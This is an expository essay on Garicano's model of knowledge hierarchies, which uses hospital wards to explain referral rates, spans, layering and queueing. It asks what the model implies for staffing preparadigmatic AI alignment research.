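# Knowledge hierarchies: how experts handle exceptions, and what this implies for alignment research

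## What a knowledge hierarchy is, and why alignment researchers might care

A knowledge hierarchy is an organisation in which people who know how to solve common problems do most of the work and refer the rest to a smaller number of people who can solve rarer ones. Hospitals, law firms and technical support desks are organised roughly this way. The economist Luis Garicano gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), and economists have since used his model to study wages, the growth of firms and international trade.

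A cardiac ward is an example of a knowledge hierarchy. Residents, who are doctors in their first years after medical school, see the patients first. Above them is a fellow, who has finished general training and is now specialising in cardiology, and above the fellow is an attending physician, who has final responsibility. Suppose a patient comes in with a fast, irregular heartbeat. The resident has treated a dozen such cases and starts the usual drug. But the same drug has made another patient's blood pressure plunge, and the resident doesn't know why. The resident asks the fellow, who has probably seen this before. If not, the fellow asks the attending. Hospitals schedule fellows to be available for these questions. Under Washington University's *Responsibilities of Cardiology Fellows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* (2016), the fellow must be available to supervise and advise residents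 from 7:30 in the morning until 5 in the afternoon, and a fellow who leaves early after a night on call must first hand over to a colleague.

The resident is the *junior*, the person who meets each problem first (Garicano calls this person a "production worker"). The fellow and the attending are *experts* (Garicano's "problem solvers"), who spend working time answering juniors' questions. An *exception* is a problem that lies outside the knowledge of the person who meets it. The plunging blood pressure is an exception for the resident but routine for the fellow. A *layer* is a group of people with the same knowledge and the same place in the order of asking, and the *span* is the number of juniors one expert can support.

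*TILES-2019*, a data set on medical residents in the intensive care unit of a large public hospital in Los Angeles, provides a real example. Each team had three layers, with one attending, one fellow and six to seven residents. Answering the fellow's questions was only part of the attending's job, which helps explain why the hospital would assign an expensive doctor to a single fellow. The fellow was also a trainee, and the attending worked with the residents directly.

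*Variation in Case Exposure During Internal Medicine Residency* describes the overnight shift at the University of Toronto, where a senior resident examines and reviews every admission to internal medicine between 5 p.m. and 8 a.m. The attending physicians, who are the top layer of the hierarchy, are out of the building, but one can be reached by phone. Presumably, asking for help is more trouble at night than during the day, so the senior resident settles more cases alone.

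Four quantities describe how such an organisation works, and Garicano's model needs all of them.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 1 − F(z0) | The share of problems that juniors pass up. Here z0 is what juniors know, and F(z0) is the share of problems they can solve with it | If residents can handle 80% of cases, the rate is 0.2 |
| Helping cost | h | The expert time one question takes, as a fraction of the time a junior needs to work on one problem | Ten minutes of the fellow's time against an hour of the resident's gives h = 1/6 |
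| Learning cost | c | The cost of learning to solve one more unit of problems | The extra training a resident needs to cover a few more conditions |
| Predictability | λ | How strongly problems are concentrated among the common ones; a low value means many unusual problems | High where most patients have the same few conditions, low in a clinic for undiagnosed illness |

An organisation can cut the referral rate by teaching its juniors more, but then every junior has to learn the rare knowledge. Or it can leave that knowledge with a few experts, who then have to spend time helping whenever somebody asks.

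### Management by exception

Managers noticed the pattern long before economists modeled it. In *Shop Management*, the American engineer Frederick Taylor (1911) described the head of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, each of which he thinks he should initial. Taylor proposed the "exception principle", under which the manager should receive only condensed reports, and an assistant should first mark anything in them that departs from past averages or from the standard, whether unusually good or unusually bad. Taylor wrote that this frees the manager to consider broader questions of policy and to judge the character and fitness of the important people below him.

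Taylor's exceptions are departures from a standard, so an assistant with a table of averages can spot them, whereas a resident has to recognise unaided that a case is beyond what residents know.

Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, came closer to the modern idea in 1924, when he remarked that routine details never reached him and that he worked on exceptions. In the 1970s the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith turned this into a general account of managers. He argued that rules and plans take care of the situations an organisation has foreseen, and that people refer the unforeseen ones upward. This works while unforeseen situations are rare. As the work becomes more uncertain, people refer more of them upward, until managers have more decisions than they have time to make. Galbraith had no equations for when this happens, but he argued that the organisation must then either reduce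 the number of questions, for instance by splitting itself into self-contained units, or find other routes for them, such as direct contact between people at the same level.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the central economic problem is how to use knowledge that nobody has in full. Much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which properties came up for sale this morning. Hayek concluded that "the man on the spot" must make the decisions that depend on such facts, and that he then needs only a little information from elsewhere to fit his plans to everyone else's. Across a whole economy, prices carry that information.

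Inside a firm or a hospital there is usually no price on a question, and people simply ask each other. Hayek's point still applies. The fellow knows more cardiology than the resident, but the resident has spent the morning with the patient, so part of the time spent on a question goes to describing what the resident saw. Hayek conceded that for scientific knowledge, a body of well-chosen experts may have the best knowledge available, though he added that this is "merely shifting the difficulty to the problem of selecting the experts". Cardiology solved that problem long ago with examinations and board certification, but it remains unsolved in a young field.

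### Supervisors who watch and experts who answer

For most of the twentieth century, economists who wrote about hierarchies worried about a different problem, control. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, begins the modern literature with Oliver Williamson's 1967 model. In its simplest version, every manager oversees the same number of people, s, and each step down the hierarchy loses some output because instructions get garbled and people slack. A firm with n layers has s^(n−1) workers at the bottom and produces (ās)^(n−1), where ā is the fraction that survives each step. If s is 5, ā is 0.9 and there are four layers, 125 workers produce about what 91 would produce in a firm without losses. The losses compound with each new layer and pay rises toward the top, so at some size the firm stops growing. Williamson took the hierarchy as given, and in this version he also took as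 given the number of people each manager oversees and the size of the loss at each step.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, supplied a reason for the loss. Their supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, so the more subordinates there are, the smaller the chance p that the firm finds out how much of the week any one of them worked. A worker whom the supervisor catches loses pay for the time not worked. A worker whom nobody checks gets the full wage w. Each worker therefore chooses the fraction of the week a that maximises

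p·u(wa) + (1 − p)·u(w) − v(a),

where u is the value of the pay to the worker and v is the burden of the work. As a lone owner hires more people, p falls and effort falls with it, so one owner can profitably watch only so many. To grow further the owner hires supervisors. But supervisors can shirk as well, so somebody has to watch them, and the firm acquires layers.

Calvo and Wellisz explain why a firm would have layers, but their supervisors know nothing about the work that the workers don't. Everyone in the model is identical, and a supervisor only reports how long other people worked. If all the workers were honest, the firm could dismiss every supervisor, but honest residents on the cardiac ward would still need the fellow when they got stuck.

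Theories of incentives also have trouble explaining managers for a deeper reason. Mookherjee points to the revelation principle, a standard theorem which implies that any division of authority can be matched by an organisation in which everyone reports what they know to the owner and the owner decides everything, leaving managers with no function. The theorem assumes that reporting and deciding cost nothing. Mookherjee grants that managerial hierarchies may exist because of the cost of processing information, which the incentive models mostly leave out.

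Garicano started from that cost. According to *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), Roy Radner had already set incentives aside and shown that a hierarchy can save time by letting many people process information in parallel. Garicano added the choice of who learns what. His model begins with no hierarchy, only people who can learn to solve some of the problems that arise in production and can ask one another for help, both at a cost. He then looked for the arrangement that produces the most for the resources it uses, and found that it was a pyramid of juniors and experts.

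Someone who has learned to solve a rare problem can solve it repeatedly, but has limited time. If that person also does routine work, the rare knowledge goes unused most of the time. If juniors handle the routine work instead, the expert can spend those hours on problems that need an expert. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg quote the economist Harold Demsetz on this point: "Direction substitutes for education." Telling a junior what to do when a rare case comes up takes less time than teaching every junior every rare case.

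The people in this model start out identical, and "expert" is the name of a job that some of them take. Experts' higher pay only makes up for what they spent on learning, so they end up no better off than juniors. Later versions of the model add differences in ability, but the pyramid does not depend on them. A survey that Garicano co-wrote extends this outlook to organisations in general, treating them as responses to their members' cognitive costs.

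In real workplaces, supervisors both monitor people and answer their questions. In the Los Angeles unit, the attending spends 10 until noon seeing all the patients with the team and reviewing the residents' work, including cases no resident had a question about. This is partly monitoring, but it also catches exceptions that residents mistook for routine cases, a kind of failure that Garicano's basic model leaves out. We therefore can't tell which theory is right from an organisation chart with many people at the bottom and few at the top, since both theories predict that shape. We need more detailed evidence, such as who knows what, or how the layers change when asking questions becomes easier.

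### Alignment research and the missing paradigm

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find ways of checking that they do. Engineers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data and reward some outputs over others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to work out afterwards what it has learned. A system can pass every test its developers think of and still behave differently in situations the tests did not cover. Some researchers work on interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained systems. Others look for ways to supervise systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check. A more theoretical group works on agent foundations, the mathematics of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them.

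People in the field often call it *preparadigmatic*. The word goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. A paradigm in Kuhn's sense is a scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles, suggests how to approach them, and sets the standard for judging proposed solutions. With a paradigm in place, most research becomes what Kuhn called normal science, or puzzle-solving, in which scientists can expect a reasonable chance of success with familiar methods.

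Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers disagree about the fundamentals. Kuhn writes that until Newton, competing schools disagreed about what light was. Each author felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and argued with the other schools as much as he studied nature. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Researchers also couldn't tell which observations mattered. Chaff that jumps to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, but almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention this, because the bounce looked mechanical. It was electrical repulsion, which later theories had to explain.

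Alignment fits much of this description. *Pre-paradigmatic*, an entry in the wiki of Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, says that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. They do roughly agree on which phenomena need explaining, so many of Dovetail's research problems are about finding definitions. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* also calls the field pre-paradigmatic, and notes that its pioneers began before deep learning took off, which explains some of the variety in approaches.

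A *preparadigmatic field* is one without agreed problems, methods or tests of what counts as a solution. The term is useful, but it has limits when applied to alignment. Kuhn based his account on the history of the natural sciences, and he set medicine, technology and law somewhat apart because they exist mainly to serve an outside need. Alignment serves such a need too, so it could acquire journals, conferences and job titles without ever having had a founding achievement like Newton's. Some parts of alignment are also much closer to routine puzzle-solving than others.

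A knowledge hierarchy depends on those things. A hospital can have residents see patients first because most patients have conditions that residents can learn to treat, because the fellow usually knows the answer when a resident doesn't, and because everyone can see whether the patient recovers. Without a stock of common problems, the juniors pass nearly everything up. The experts may then run out of hours, as Galbraith feared, or find that they can't answer the question either. And if nobody has a test for a good answer, the juniors can get a wrong one back and mistake it for a solution.

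This matters to anyone deciding how to staff a research group. If alignment is like cardiology, an organisation with one experienced researcher should hire half a dozen juniors and have the experienced researcher answer their questions. Those questions might take up all of the experienced researcher's time without bringing the hardest problems closer to a solution if alignment is more like electricity before Franklin. Garicano's model was built for work with common problems that people can learn to solve. The question for alignment is what happens to the pyramid when most problems are exceptions, including some that nobody yet knows how to solve.

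## How the model decides who learns what and who asks whom

Garicano begins with a person who has nobody to ask and must decide how much is worth learning, such as a doctor who runs a remote clinic. One patient comes in each hour with one problem. The hour produces one treated patient if the doctor knows how to solve the problem, and nothing otherwise.

Garicano gives every possible problem a number z and assumes that each hour's problem is drawn at random from a known distribution. The numbering is arbitrary, so he orders problems from most common to rarest. F(z) is the probability that an hour's problem is numbered z or lower. The density f(z) measures how often problems near z come up, so it falls as z rises.

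Learning all the problems from 0 to z costs cz. Both c and output are per hour of work, so a year of training counts as a small charge on each hour of a long career. After learning costs, the doctor produces

F(z) − cz.

Learning slightly more adds f(z) treated patients and costs c. The doctor should therefore keep learning until

f(z*) = c

and ignore everything rarer. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, add that f(0) must be larger than c. Otherwise even the most common problem comes up too seldom to repay the trouble of learning it, and the doctor should learn nothing.

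The exponential distribution, F(z) = 1 − e^(−λz), is convenient here, with λ as the predictability of the work. The share of patients the doctor can't treat is then 1 − F(z*) = c/λ, from the condition f(z*) = c. If c/λ is 0.2, the doctor learns to treat 80% of patients. Learning costs the equivalent of 0.32 treated patients an hour, which leaves a net output of 0.48. Hiring more doctors who work alone wouldn't help the other 20%, because each would face the same costs, learn the same problems and be unable to treat the same patients.

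### Asking for help

Garicano then lets people ask each other for help. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg list three assumptions about the helping cost h. First, the person asked bears all of it. Second, they bear it even if they don't know the answer, because it takes time to understand a question and work out whether they can help. Third, h is less than 1, because the expert only explains the solution and the junior carries it out.

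An organisation can have any number of layers. For each layer, the choices are how many people belong to it, which problems they learn, whom they ask and in what order, and how they divide their time between working on problems and answering questions. The best arrangement produces the most output per person after subtracting learning costs.

Rare knowledge is more worth learning for an expert who answers for n juniors, because the expert can use it whenever any of the juniors' patients needs it. In Garicano and Prat's two-layer example, the expert therefore keeps learning until n·f(z) = c. With the exponential distribution and c/λ at 0.2, a doctor working alone would not learn to solve 20% of problems, while for an expert who answers for six juniors that share would fall to about 3%.

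### Who does what

In the best arrangement, each person either works on problems or answers questions, and nobody does both. Suppose a fellow spends a share t of the day answering residents' questions and the rest seeing patients. If a day of answering is worth A and a day of seeing patients is worth B, the fellow's day is worth

tA + (1 − t)B.

The last hour of answering is worth as much as the first, because the hospital can always hire more residents who will have questions. So the fellow should answer questions all day if A is larger than B, and never if B is larger. (A hospital with only two residents might not have enough questions to fill the day, but Garicano ignores such limits.) The people who see patients should all have the same knowledge. They face the same mix of problems and can ask the same experts, so whatever is best for one to learn is best for the others.

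Experts therefore should not learn what juniors know. The fellow no longer sees patients first and gets a question only after a resident has failed to answer it, so the fellow would never use the residents' knowledge. If n1 fellows each learned a stretch of problems of length ε that the residents could already solve, the hospital would pay n1·c·ε and treat no more patients than before.

This still leaves open which problems the juniors should learn. Suppose the residents had learned to handle a rare inflammation of the heart muscle, which 2 in 100 patients have, and left a common irregular heartbeat, which 10 in 100 have, to the fellow. Suppose also that both take equally long to learn, that each question takes ten minutes of the fellow's time, and that the residents and the fellow now swap these two pieces of knowledge.

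| Per 100 patients | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Residents treat without help | 72 | 80 |
| Residents refer to the fellow | 28 | 20 |
| Fellow's time spent on questions | 280 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Residents and fellow treat in total | 95 | 95 |

Nobody has learned more than before, and the hospital treats just as many patients, but the fellow has gained 80 free minutes. The hospital can use that time to support more residents, so the original arrangement can't have been the best one.

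The argument works for any pair of this kind. Suppose juniors know a short stretch of problems near z′, experts know an equally long stretch near z, and the experts' problems are more common, so that f(z) > f(z′). If both stretches have length ε, a swap reduces the expert time that each problem needs by about

h·ε·[f(z) − f(z′)],

which is positive. Such a swap is possible as long as juniors know anything rarer than something the experts know. In the best arrangement, therefore, juniors know the problems from 0 to z0, the first layer of experts knows those from z0 to some higher point Z1, the next layer knows those from Z1 to Z2, and so on.

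Juniors should also ask the layers in that order. Of the 20 patients that the residents refer after the swap, suppose the fellow can treat 15 and the attending 3. If residents ask the fellow first, the fellow hears 20 questions and the attending hears the remaining 5, or 25 in total. If they ask the attending first, the attending hears 20 and the fellow 17, or 37 in total. The difference comes from the assumption that a question takes up an expert's time even when the expert can't answer it. Neither expert can treat the last two patients, so in either order each of them takes up twenty minutes of expert time without any benefit.

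### Why the organisation is a pyramid

Suppose there are n0 juniors, each of whom meets one problem an hour. They refer a share 1 − F(z0) of these problems, and each referral takes h hours of expert time. The number of experts in the first layer must then be

n1 = h·[1 − F(z0)]·n0.

Since h and the referral rate are both fractions, n1 is smaller than n0. (Rearranging the equation gives the span.) The second layer gets only the problems that the first could not solve, so

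n2 = h·[1 − F(Z1)]·n0.

The next layer up is smaller still, because Z1 is larger than z0 and fewer problems lie beyond it. If a hospital has 120 residents who can treat 80% of patients and fellows who can treat another 15%, and each question takes ten minutes, it needs 4 fellows and 1 attending.

*Coase Meets Bellman* (Kikuchi, Nishimura and colleagues, 2019) uses a different method and also finds that each layer of management is larger than the one above it. It solves a version of the model with dynamic programming, which economists normally use to choose a sequence of actions over time. Here, layers of management take the place of moments in time.

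But the upper part of the pyramid depends on questions taking equally long at every layer. If the attending needed forty minutes for each question instead of ten, the hospital would need 4 attendings, as many as it has fellows. The longer time seems quite possible, since the attending only gets questions that a fellow couldn't answer.

If c/λ stays at 0.2 and the attending can deal with another 3% of patients, the hospital treats 98% in total. After subtracting learning costs, its 125 doctors treat 0.62 patients per person per hour, compared with 0.48 if everyone worked alone. Output would rise further, to 0.73, if the residents learned to treat only half of all patients and the hospital replaced the fellows and the attending with ten experts who could deal with the rest up to 98%. The hospital would employ five more experts, but output would rise because 120 residents would each have much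 less to learn.

### Hard problems, and experts who need the basics

So far the problems have differed only in how common they are. They could instead be equally common but differ in how long they take to learn. Garicano gets the same structure, with juniors learning the easiest problems and experts the harder ones, though for a different reason. Suppose one condition takes a day to learn and another takes five. If the 120 residents learn the hard one and the 4 fellows learn the easy one, training takes 604 days in total. If they swap, it takes 140. The number of questions stays the same because the two conditions are equally common. Swapping saves time because the hospital has many more residents than fellows, so the fellows should learn the condition that takes longer.

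Real problems differ both in how often they come up and in how long they take to learn. Juniors should learn the problems for which learning time divided by frequency is low. Residents can therefore handle a rare condition that takes five minutes to learn and leave the fellow a common one that takes three years.

A more serious difficulty is that experts, like the cardiology fellow, often can't learn the rare problems without first learning the common ones. Garicano also worked through this case, and Garicano and Prat assume it in their two-layer example. The knowledge of different layers must then overlap, and everyone above the bottom layer has learned things that they will never be asked about.

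This waste is larger in higher layers. In the hospital with 120 residents, the residents would already know about half of what the fellows had learned, and people lower down would already know more than three quarters of what the attending had learned.

This makes extra layers harder to justify. The hospital could manage without an attending if the 4 fellows learned the last 3% of problems themselves, at a cost of 0.73 in the units used above. An attending who could learn only those problems would cost 0.18 to train, and the saving of 0.55 would nearly cover the attending's time. But an attending who also had to learn all the more common problems would cost 0.78 to train, more than the 0.73 saved on the fellows. Organisations in which knowledge builds on itself should therefore have few layers, though juniors still take the common problems and refer questions to a smaller group above them.

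### What the model assumes

These results depend on assumptions that fit some kinds of work much better than others.

- Nobody can tell in advance who knows the answer. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg put it that workers "don't know what they don't know": a junior who is stuck learns only that the problem is beyond juniors. When people can label their problems, they don't need a hierarchy to find the right expert, and Garicano and Prat point out that doctors and lawyers sell their services on the open market. Carmona and Laohakunakorn (2024), in *Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems*, let people learn to identify a problem without learning to solve it. If identifying costs as much as solving, Garicano's hierarchy is still best. If it is cheap, juniors identify the problems that neither they nor the top experts can solve and send each one directly to someone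 who can. Whatever they can neither solve nor identify goes to the top. On the ward, this would mean sending 15 of the 20 referred patients to the fellow and the other 5 straight to the attending, which takes 20 questions instead of 25.

- Juniors can tell whether they have solved a problem, so they never mistake an exception for a routine case.

- Problems lie on a single scale. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, a paper about AI and wages, drop this assumption and let a problem require two kinds of knowledge. Their model also applies to two human specialists, say a statistician and a biologist. Suppose that out of 100 problems both can solve 40, only the statistician can solve 30, only the biologist can solve 20, and neither can solve 10. The biologist would solve 60% of new problems, but 67% of those on which the statistician has already failed, because the statistician has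 removed many that would have defeated the biologist. Referral can then be worthwhile even if answering a question takes as long as starting a new problem. With a single scale, where the expert can solve everything the junior can, the problems left over are always harder than average, and referral pays only because answering is quick.

- The same problem never comes up twice. A junior therefore learns nothing from an expert's answer, whereas a real resident who has asked about a strange drop in blood pressure will probably recognise the next one.

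- Questions never have to wait. Ide and Talamàs note that the standard models treat an organisation as if it were very large and pooled its questions, so that experts are neither idle nor overloaded. A single fellow can easily get three questions at once and then none for an hour.

- Everyone starts out identical, so the organisation never has to discover who would make a good expert. In the later versions with differences in ability, which Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe, the ablest people become experts, and the best of them work with the best juniors, who ask fewer questions and so let an expert's knowledge reach a larger team.

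- People do what is best for the organisation. Juniors don't hide their failures and experts don't brush off questions. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) puts incentives back in. Its tasks differ in how well others can monitor them rather than in how often they come up, and what people learn from one task helps them judge the work on similar tasks. People higher up report on those below, and these reports affect pay. Who should do which task then depends partly on who will be able to judge whom.

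- Somebody finds the best arrangement. Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) tested this in a laboratory, with groups whose members chose what to learn and how to use it. When the work required diverse knowledge, the efficient solution was for one member to learn the rare problems and stand ready to help the others. Most groups eventually settled on an efficient division of labour, but it took them time, and some settled on an inefficient one. These groups were at least working on tasks for which an efficient arrangement existed and the experimenters knew what it was.

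## What sets the number of juniors an expert can support

The span follows from the equation for the number of experts in the first layer, n1 = h·[1 − F(z0)]·n0. With a single expert, n1 is 1, and the juniors' questions exactly fill the expert's working hours when the number of juniors is

n = 1 / (h × (1 − F(z0))).

If residents can treat 80% of patients and each question takes ten minutes, one fellow can support 30 residents, as in the hospital with 120 residents and 4 fellows. If the residents could treat 90%, the fellow could support 60, and at 95% the fellow could support 120. Each gain in what juniors know therefore adds more to the span than the previous gain of the same size.

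The intensive care unit in Los Angeles had only six or seven residents for each fellow. The 80% and the ten minutes are illustrative, and real fellows have other duties, but a gap this large suggests that the formula is missing something. Waiting time, which the model ignores, probably explains much of the gap.

### When the organisation also chooses what people know

The formula above takes the juniors' knowledge as given, but the organisation can choose it. Garicano solved this more general case exactly, assuming that problems are exponentially distributed and that the organisation can have any number of layers.

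The solution is simple because, with an exponential distribution, the remaining problems are spread out in the same way however many common ones the lower layers remove. An expert who learns a further stretch of problems of length x can therefore answer a share 1 − e^(−λx) of incoming questions, whether the people below can handle half of all problems or 99% of them. Every layer of experts faces the same choice, learns the same amount and passes up the same share of its questions. If that share is 1/s, each layer of experts is s times as large as the one above it.

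Let D be the cost to the organisation, in expert time and training, of one more referred problem. Juniors should learn until slightly more knowledge saves only as much as it costs:

λ × (1 − F(z0)) × D = c.

Experts should do the same, except that an expert hears 1/h questions in the time a junior meets one problem, so an expert's knowledge gets more use:

(1/h) × λ × (1/s) × D = c.

Together these conditions give a referral rate of 1/(h × s). Substituting that into the span formula gives n = s, so each expert in the first layer supports s juniors, the same ratio as between higher layers.

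To find s, note that a person must be worth the same in either job, or the organisation would gain by moving people from one to the other. Call this common value y. It is also the output per head. A junior's hour is worth one solved problem, less the expected cost of referring it and the cost of the junior's own learning. (With no limit on layers, somebody eventually solves every problem.) An expert's hour is worth D for each question answered, less the cost of the expert's learning. So

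y = 1 − D/(h × s) − c × z0 and y = (1/h) × (1 − 1/s) × D − c × x.

Setting the two equal and substituting for D, z0 and x leaves

- span: s = λ/c − ln h
- referral rate: 1/(h × s)
- output per head: 1 − (c/λ) × (1 + ln(h × s)).

For example, if h is 0.3 and λ/c is 10, the span is 10 + 1.2 = 11.2, the referral rate is 30%, and output per head is 0.78. People working alone would learn to solve 90% of problems and produce 0.67 each after learning costs. Juniors in the hierarchy learn to solve only 70%, so their learning cost is about half as high. The first layer of experts can answer 91% of the questions it gets, so fewer than 3% of the original problems go higher.

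The assumption that the number of layers is unlimited matters less than the assumption that experts can skip the common problems. An organisation with 1,000 juniors would need 89 experts in the first layer, 8 in the second and less than one full-time person in the third. If experts had to learn the common problems too, the gain over working alone would be smaller.

### Cheaper questions, cheaper learning and less predictable work

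Garicano used the solution to work out how the organisation should change when the helping cost, the learning cost or the predictability of the work changes. Halving each in turn from the same starting point gives the following results.

| | Span | Referral rate | Output per head | Output per head, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (h = 0.3, λ/c = 10) | 11.2 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
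| Helping cost halved | 11.9 | 56% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Learning cost halved | 21.2 | 16% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Predictability halved | 6.2 | 54% | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Faster communication widens an expert's span and makes juniors know less, although in this example the span barely changes. If juniors kept the same knowledge, an expert who could answer in half the time would support twice as many, or 22.4. But when each answer takes less time, the organisation does better to train juniors less and let them ask more. They then refer almost twice as many problems, which uses up nearly all the time the expert saved. Most of the benefit comes as lower training costs, so a hospital that gave its residents a good messaging system and then counted residents per fellow might wrongly conclude that the system had achieved nothing.

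Easier learning also widens the span, but by making juniors know more. They ask about half as often, so each expert can support nearly twice as many juniors. The hierarchy's advantage over working alone falls from 0.11 to 0.06, because its purpose is to reduce how much people need to learn.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, distinguish two kinds of information technology. Email and mobile phones make it easier to ask someone, while databases and search make it easier to find out for oneself. In their model, easier communication adds layers to the hierarchy and moves more of the problem-solving to the top. Easier access to knowledge lets people at every layer solve more, and it reduces the number of layers if communication is difficult enough.

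Less predictable work narrows the span and raises the referral rate. In the formulas, halving λ has the same effect on span, referral rate and output as doubling the learning cost c, because only the ratio λ/c matters. But the two changes affect learning differently. Juniors learn only about half as much when c doubles. When the work becomes half as predictable, they learn slightly more but still refer 54% of their problems, because what they know comes up less often. The experts have to learn about 50% more, and the share of questions they can answer falls from 91% to 84%. People working alone lose the most output, so the hierarchy's advantage grows to 0.20. That advantage can't keep growing indefinitely, because at low enough values of λ/c juniors have nothing worth learning.

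These results apply to an organisation that can add any number of experts, even half a person. A small firm usually has one person at the top, whose time it cannot double. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe a 2012 version of the model, by Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg, that requires exactly one such person. In that version, whether growth makes juniors more or less knowledgeable depends on whether the firm adds a layer. Suppose a firm has one expert and 11 juniors who refer 30% of their problems, and it wants 22 juniors. With h still at 0.3, the referral rate has to fall to 15%, so every junior must learn more. If the firm adds a layer instead, the juniors can learn less than before, because the firm has more expert time and can leave the rare problems to a few people.

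### Why better juniors should work with better experts

In Garicano's original model it doesn't matter which junior works with which expert, because people start out identical. Once they differ in ability, it does. The simplest version is a two-layer model from 2004, which Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg set out in their later survey. It has no learning. A junior can solve a fixed share zp of all problems, and an expert a larger share zm, which includes everything the junior can solve. The expert's span is 1/(h × (1 − zp)), and the team solves

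zm / (h × (1 − zp))

problems an hour. The expert's ability determines how many of the team's problems get solved, while the juniors' ability determines how large the team can be.

Suppose a hospital has two fellows, one who can treat 95% of patients and one who can treat 80%. It also has 16 strong residents, who can treat 75%, and 8 weaker ones, who can treat 50%. Each question takes fifteen minutes, so h is 0.25. Either fellow can support all 16 strong residents or all 8 weaker ones.

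| | Better fellow with stronger residents | Better fellow with weaker residents |
|---|---|---|
| Better fellow's team treats | 0.95 × 16 = 15.2 | 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 |
| Other fellow's team treats | 0.80 × 8 = 6.4 | 0.80 × 16 = 12.8 |
| Patients treated per hour | 21.6 | 20.4 |

The same 26 people treat more patients when the better fellow works with the stronger residents. The better fellow is needed only for the 15% of patients that the other fellow cannot treat, and a team of 16 sees twice as many of those patients as a team of 8. The weaker residents need more help, but much of it is with cases that either fellow can treat. As Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg put it, the most skilled experts need shielding from easy questions.

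The conclusion depends on the juniors learning nothing from the answers they get. If a year with the better fellow would turn a weaker resident into a strong one, the hospital might reasonably give up 1.2 patients an hour for that year.

In the 2004 model, people of middling ability work alone if asking questions takes enough time. They know enough that an expert's help would add little, but not enough for others to consult them. When communication takes less time, the best experts lead larger teams, so they earn more relative to other experts. Juniors of different ability end up with more similar experts, and the pay differences among juniors shrink.

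Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's fuller model has many layers and again includes learning, which is easier for abler people. The less able learn less than they would if they worked alone, because they can ask for help, and the most able learn more, because they can apply what they know to many people's problems. The same matching could arise inside firms, through consultants who charge for answers, or through a market in which people sell the problems they can't solve. In that market, a problem sells for less if a very able person has failed to solve it, because the failure shows that it is hard.

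All of this requires people to know how able everyone is. Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo showed in 2014, according to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey, that a simple fee for each answer is inefficient when experts can exaggerate their knowledge and juniors can misdescribe their problems. An arrangement like a law partnership solves this because the experts own the output and pay the juniors partly by results, so an expert who can't answer questions bears the loss.

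### Questions that have to wait

Every formula so far assumes that questions never wait and that the expert is busy all day. Real questions come in bursts, and an expert can't save idle time for the next rush.

Queueing theory, which began with telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, deals with this problem. In the simplest case one person answers, questions arrive independently at random, and the time each answer takes varies according to an exponential distribution. Chen, Chung and Chen (2019), in *Employee business at various levels of a hierarchy*, apply this case to each level of an organisation that handles cases. If an expert can answer μ questions an hour and a questions arrive, a question takes on average

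1/(μ − a)

hours from when the junior asks to when the expert finishes answering. As a approaches μ, this time grows without limit.

In the example with a span of 11.2, an answer takes 18 minutes if a junior's problem takes an hour. The expert can therefore answer 3.33 questions an hour, which is how many the juniors ask. At 90% of that load, 3 questions arrive each hour and each takes 1/(3.33 − 3) = 3 hours, including 18 minutes for the answer and a wait nine times as long. At 50% of that load, the wait is as long as the answer.

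| Juniors per expert | Share of the expert's time spent answering | Average wait before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 50% | 18 minutes |
| 8.4 | 75% | 54 minutes |
| 10.1 | 90% | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 11.2 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A usable span is therefore smaller than the formula implies, and how much smaller depends on how long a question can wait. Questions in intensive care can't wait long. If answers take ten minutes and the referral rate is 20%, a fellow with 27 residents would be busy 90% of the time, and a resident whose patient's blood pressure was plunging would wait an hour and a half on average. With seven residents, the average wait is three minutes. The fellow then spends less than a quarter of the day on questions, but most of the unused time is needed to keep the fellow available. A research group whose questions can wait until tomorrow can keep its expert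 much busier.

These figures assume that juniors start on another problem while they wait. If they stop work instead, the queue can't grow without limit, because people who are waiting don't ask new questions. But with 11 juniors and one expert in the same example, each junior would lose about a fifth of their time to waiting for answers or listening to them, and the expert would still be idle for about a fifth of the time. Statisticians were working on this kind of problem by 1950, for factory operators who each looked after several machines. Cohen, Rozenes and Faccio (2016), in *Modeling a Manager's Work as a Service Activity*, similarly treat a manager's tasks as a queue and use this model to choose how many people a manager supervises.

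Waits are much shorter when experts share a queue. At 90% load, the average wait is nine times the length of an answer with one expert, about four times with two, and about two thirds of the length of an answer with ten, or 12 minutes in the example. Garicano's formula is therefore a reasonable approximation for a large organisation whose experts can stand in for one another, but a poor one for a small group with a single expert or a group whose experts each know different things.

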